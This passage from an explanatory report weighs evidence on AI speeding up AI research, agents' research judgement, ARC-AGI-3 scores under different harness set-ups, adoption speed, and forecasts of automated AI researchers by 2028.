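A single estimate of the speed-up can't show which case applies, because both start with AI making research faster. Researchers would need to see the speed-up itself grow over time. Recent estimates for Anthropic rise, but they are too few and too uncertain to establish a trend. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5, the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR then found 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. All three cover much of the same period, and METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models.

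METR also looked for limits that would stop the loop, and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' effort, and thinks computing power may become a more important limit.

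Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, focuses on how much agents can do alone. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, based on OpenAI's data, or about nine minutes, based on Google's. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates or *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid self-improvement, would predict.

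He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools, so those don't easily explain the gap. The exact number of minutes is less reliable because task lengths and outcomes are both estimates. A researcher given the same requests might also fail at some of them, and nobody has measured how many.

Naam's results and METR's conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them rather than through fully autonomous contributions. An assistant that needs a new instruction every 15 minutes can still save a researcher half a day. But it couldn't run a research programme without that researcher, so people's time would still limit the loop. METR did see some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

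The companies expect this limit to weaken. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, and says it is making strong progress. In *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credits self-improvement with the recent leap in Google's models but offers no measurement. Anthropic has described three possible futures, including one in which AI develops its successors by itself. The Decoder reports that the company sees itself on a different path, where efficiency keeps improving and people keep control of the direction.

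Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the curve used. A straight line through Anthropic's values for February and August 2026 reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 95% in March 2027. Both projections assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 25% was. OpenAI's success rates suggest that some of it is harder, since its agents already handle most monitoring requests but only a quarter of those for serving code.

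## What do these cases show about general capability?

General capability is the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. The cases so far seem to conflict on how much of it AI systems have. Airliners still carry two pilots, while GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of the hardest problems in FrontierMath. People commonly draw four conclusions from facts like these, but the evidence doesn't fully support any of them.

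### Pilots and general ability

The fact that people still fly airliners is weak evidence that AI lacks general ability, because airlines might keep their pilots even if an AI system could do the job. The inference also assumes that a system with general ability could fly an airliner, which is more plausible.

If a system as good as an experienced crew had appeared last year, its maker would still need to show that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and regulators have no settled method for showing this about a learned component. European rules would still require two pilots. Removing one would save about $3,600 on the 12-hour flight in the earlier example, before the cost of new cockpits. The maker would also face more liability, since no pilot could share the blame for a wrong decision. A single crash that led to $500 million in claims would cancel the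 savings from nearly 140,000 such flights.

Pilots would therefore almost certainly still be flying even if such a system existed. If the chance of seeing them today were 98% with the system and 100% without it, seeing them should reduce the odds that it exists by only 2%.

Airline cockpits also contain no frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), so airline flying provides no evidence of what those models can do. Waymo has replaced drivers with software that can only drive, which shows that a system can replace a person without having general ability.

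A more informative test would compare the newest models with airline crews in the same simulator, using faults as confusing as those on Qantas flight 32. Even if the models clearly outperformed the crews, this would show that they are capable, but not that they are reliable enough to be certified.

### Mathematics and other intellectual work

How difficult a task is for people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for an AI system. This weakens the opposite argument, that if AI can do research mathematics, which is among the hardest intellectual work people do, it should be able to do most easier work too. That reasoning is roughly right for people, since someone who can prove a new theorem can usually learn to play a simple puzzle game.

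Researchers call this uneven pattern of ability the jagged frontier. The name comes from a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. It helped them with most tasks, but on one that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who did not. More recently, Kapoor and colleagues noted that agents working from a screen can handle tasks only a tenth to a hundredth as long as those they can handle in text.

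Mathematics stands out partly because its results are easy to check, which makes it easier to train models to do mathematics. Easy checking also affects which successes are reported. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems in mathematics and 1,000 in history, and gets 3% right in each. A proof checker picks out the 30 correct proofs, and the company announces 30 discoveries. The 30 good history essays go unreported because someone would have to read all 1,000 to find them.

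The public record would then suggest a large difference in ability where none existed. A list of mathematical successes is therefore weak evidence of ability in other fields, and the lack of a similar list for history doesn't prove that the model is bad at history. Direct tests are necessary, and the shadow evaluations are among the few that exist for research.

In law, an easily scored test can be misleading. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which rewards subject knowledge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that this score reveals very little about the ability to practise law. The tasks whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing legal filings, are the hardest to evaluate.

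### How quickly do hard tests fall?

Some people accept that agents are bad at open-ended research today but expect this to change soon, because AI systems have solved other hard tests within months. ARC-AGI-3 is the best recent example. It is a set of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

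*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

It also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other set-up, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

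The missing memory greatly affects scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra, using the adapter, scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best standard score.

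The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a uniform set-up keeps comparisons between companies fair. Both scores are useful, as long as nobody mixes them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used the adapter for Astra but the standard set-up for Sol. With the standard set-up, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement over Sol.

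At least some people can solve each game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Models improved very quickly on an unfamiliar kind of task, and some of their apparent lack of ability was due to a lack of memory. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so a player soon finds out whether a guess about the rules is right, while a researcher who drops a good idea too early may never learn that it was good.

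Reliability has improved much more slowly than performance on the games. Across the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents could have research judgement within a year if it improves as fast as performance on the games did, but it will take longer if its progress is more like that of reliability. Nobody has yet measured research judgement often enough to know which is more likely.

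Narayanan, who helped run the shadow evaluations, acknowledges in a later note that agents may overcome these failures soon. He still doubts that progress will be explosive, but now for other reasons.

### Why is research judgement poor?

Agents might judge research badly because the models lack the ability, because their training never rewarded good judgement, or because the scaffold prevents them from using the ability they have. The existing evidence is thin. Changing the scaffold in the shadow evaluations produced different mistakes but no better paper, which is weak evidence against the scaffold explanation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, mentions more encouraging results. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste"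 on tasks with checkable answers. If that holds up, a basic lack of ability becomes less likely, although choosing well on a checkable task is different from abandoning a plan after three days of work.

Researchers could begin to separate the three explanations with the logs they already have. For example, one shadow agent dropped two of its three methods after five hours. Researchers could cut the log just before that decision, give the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model and to several human experts, and ask each what to do next. If the fresh copy agreed with the experts, that would suggest the model can judge the evidence but something about the long run interfered. The obvious fix would then be better handling of memory and context.

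If the fresh copy made the same mistake, the next step would be to train the model on thousands of such decisions from finished projects with known outcomes, then test it on decisions from another field. A large improvement would mean that the original training had lacked the right signal. No improvement would suggest a deeper lack of ability, although a poor training method would give the same result.

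The final test would be to have each version of the agent carry out whole projects, and have experts grade the papers without knowing which version wrote them. To detect a rise in acceptable papers from 10% to 50%, researchers would need about 20 questions for each version. Comparing the original agent, a better scaffold and a retrained model would take 60 runs, or $180,000 in model fees at $3,000 a run. Any large AI company could afford that. It would be harder to find 20 good unpublished papers and authors willing to grade the results.

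### From capability to deployment

The last of the four conclusions is that a capable system will be in use soon after it exists. *AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known case against this. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and people and organisations deciding to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect transformative effects to take decades even if the methods improve very quickly.

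Safety concerns cause some of the delay. Epic's hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing it could use the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Organisations also need time to change. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

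The self-driving car is their main example of a slow feedback loop. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through experience, but that took more than two decades because companies can't safely put untested cars on every road.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive users, not the most careful ones. Hospitals may have no good sepsis predictor, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The paper also disputes that learning from experience must take so long. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a future AI that learns as efficiently wouldn't need two decades on the road.

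Much of this disagreement comes from treating automation and augmentation as the same thing. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan is still responsible for the plan, so nobody has to approve the software for that use, and augmentation can spread within months. Renewing prescriptions without a doctor's approval or flying without a second pilot requires a regulator's consent, and for such uses the view that adoption is slow fits the record well.

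The more serious reply is that AI companies need almost nobody's permission to use their own models. If research inside these companies is enough to produce vastly more capable systems, slow adoption in hospitals and cockpits won't delay that. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a central question as whether companies can develop general AI without learning from the outside world. The evidence from mathematics and coding suggests that they can make a lot of progress this way. This is much less clear for medicine, management or laboratory science, where a good result may depend on knowledge nobody has written down.

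Narayanan adds that handing tasks to AI need not make research faster. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but he finds that they ship only moderately faster, with no clear improvement for users. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. That expectation is a reasonable default, though AI research may involve less of this work than most jobs do.

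### What forecasters expect by 2028

The disagreement is now large enough for the next two years to settle part of it.

| Forecaster | Date | What they expect by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers, probably in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | About an even chance of AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time |
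| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Less than an even chance of the same |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 and later | More automated tasks, with people still needed between them and no sudden break |

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

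The group's August update included a simple way to calculate that date. It assumes that the speed-up from AI, minus one, doubles at a steady rate. If AI now makes coding u times as fast, an automated coder needs a speed-up of U, and the doubling time is d months, then the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median values were a speed-up of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, ending in May 2028. But he put the lower bound for today's speed-up at about 1.04. That value gives a wait of 44 months, ending in spring 2030, so uncertainty about today's speed-up moves the forecast by two years.

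In November the group revised its forecasts much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

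Their main reason was METR's review of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI makes progress there 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a figure by November below 4%. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but the figure is very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the increase, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration would put AI's own contribution between about 1.2 (1.3/1.06) and 2.1 (3/1.4). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

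Others who take rapid progress seriously draw different conclusions from the same report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.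 If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, while the median date from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, is 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of only about 20% by 2039.

The demanding definition doesn't explain the gap, because the AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is about equally demanding. The panel's question adds some delay, because the system must be on sale and most panelists must acknowledge it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises the wording of an earlier question that also asked about panelists' future judgements. The panel also answered before METR's review, and its question didn't assume that development would go as fast as possible. But these differences can't plausibly account for a gap of two decades.

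The panel's forecast for the eight-hour milestone may soon prove too late. During the survey, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year. Naam's comparison implies that benchmark-based estimates already put the time horizon of OpenAI's models at nearly nine hours (33 × 16 minutes), compared with 16 minutes on the company's real work. If METR confirms an eight-hour horizon in 2027, the experts should move that forecast earlier. They should move their AGI date less, unless agents also start to pass expert-graded trials in professions far from software.

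For the AI Futures Project, the most important evidence is whether the AI speed-up keeps growing. One of its calculations uses a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, so the part above 1 grows by a factor of 3.5. If that part grew by the same factor over the next six months, the speed-up would be about 3.5 in May 2027 (1 + 0.7 × 3.5). If a review that month still found 1.7, the group should push its dates back considerably. It should also do so if agents fail shadow evaluations for another year, because replacing every human researcher requires the judgement those evaluations test.

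Narayanan and Kapoor have said that a single model release shouldn't settle whether their thesis is right. When GPT-5 disappointed people and interest in their essay rose, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology, their guide to the essay, that people who reacted this way had misunderstood the thesis. By the same reasoning, Astra's scores don't refute it. Evidence about whole processes should change their minds, for example if an AI company removed people from the work between tasks and then advanced several times as fast. Outside the AI industry, evidence against the thesis would include regulators letting learned systems make safety-critical decisions alone within months of the first convincing tests.
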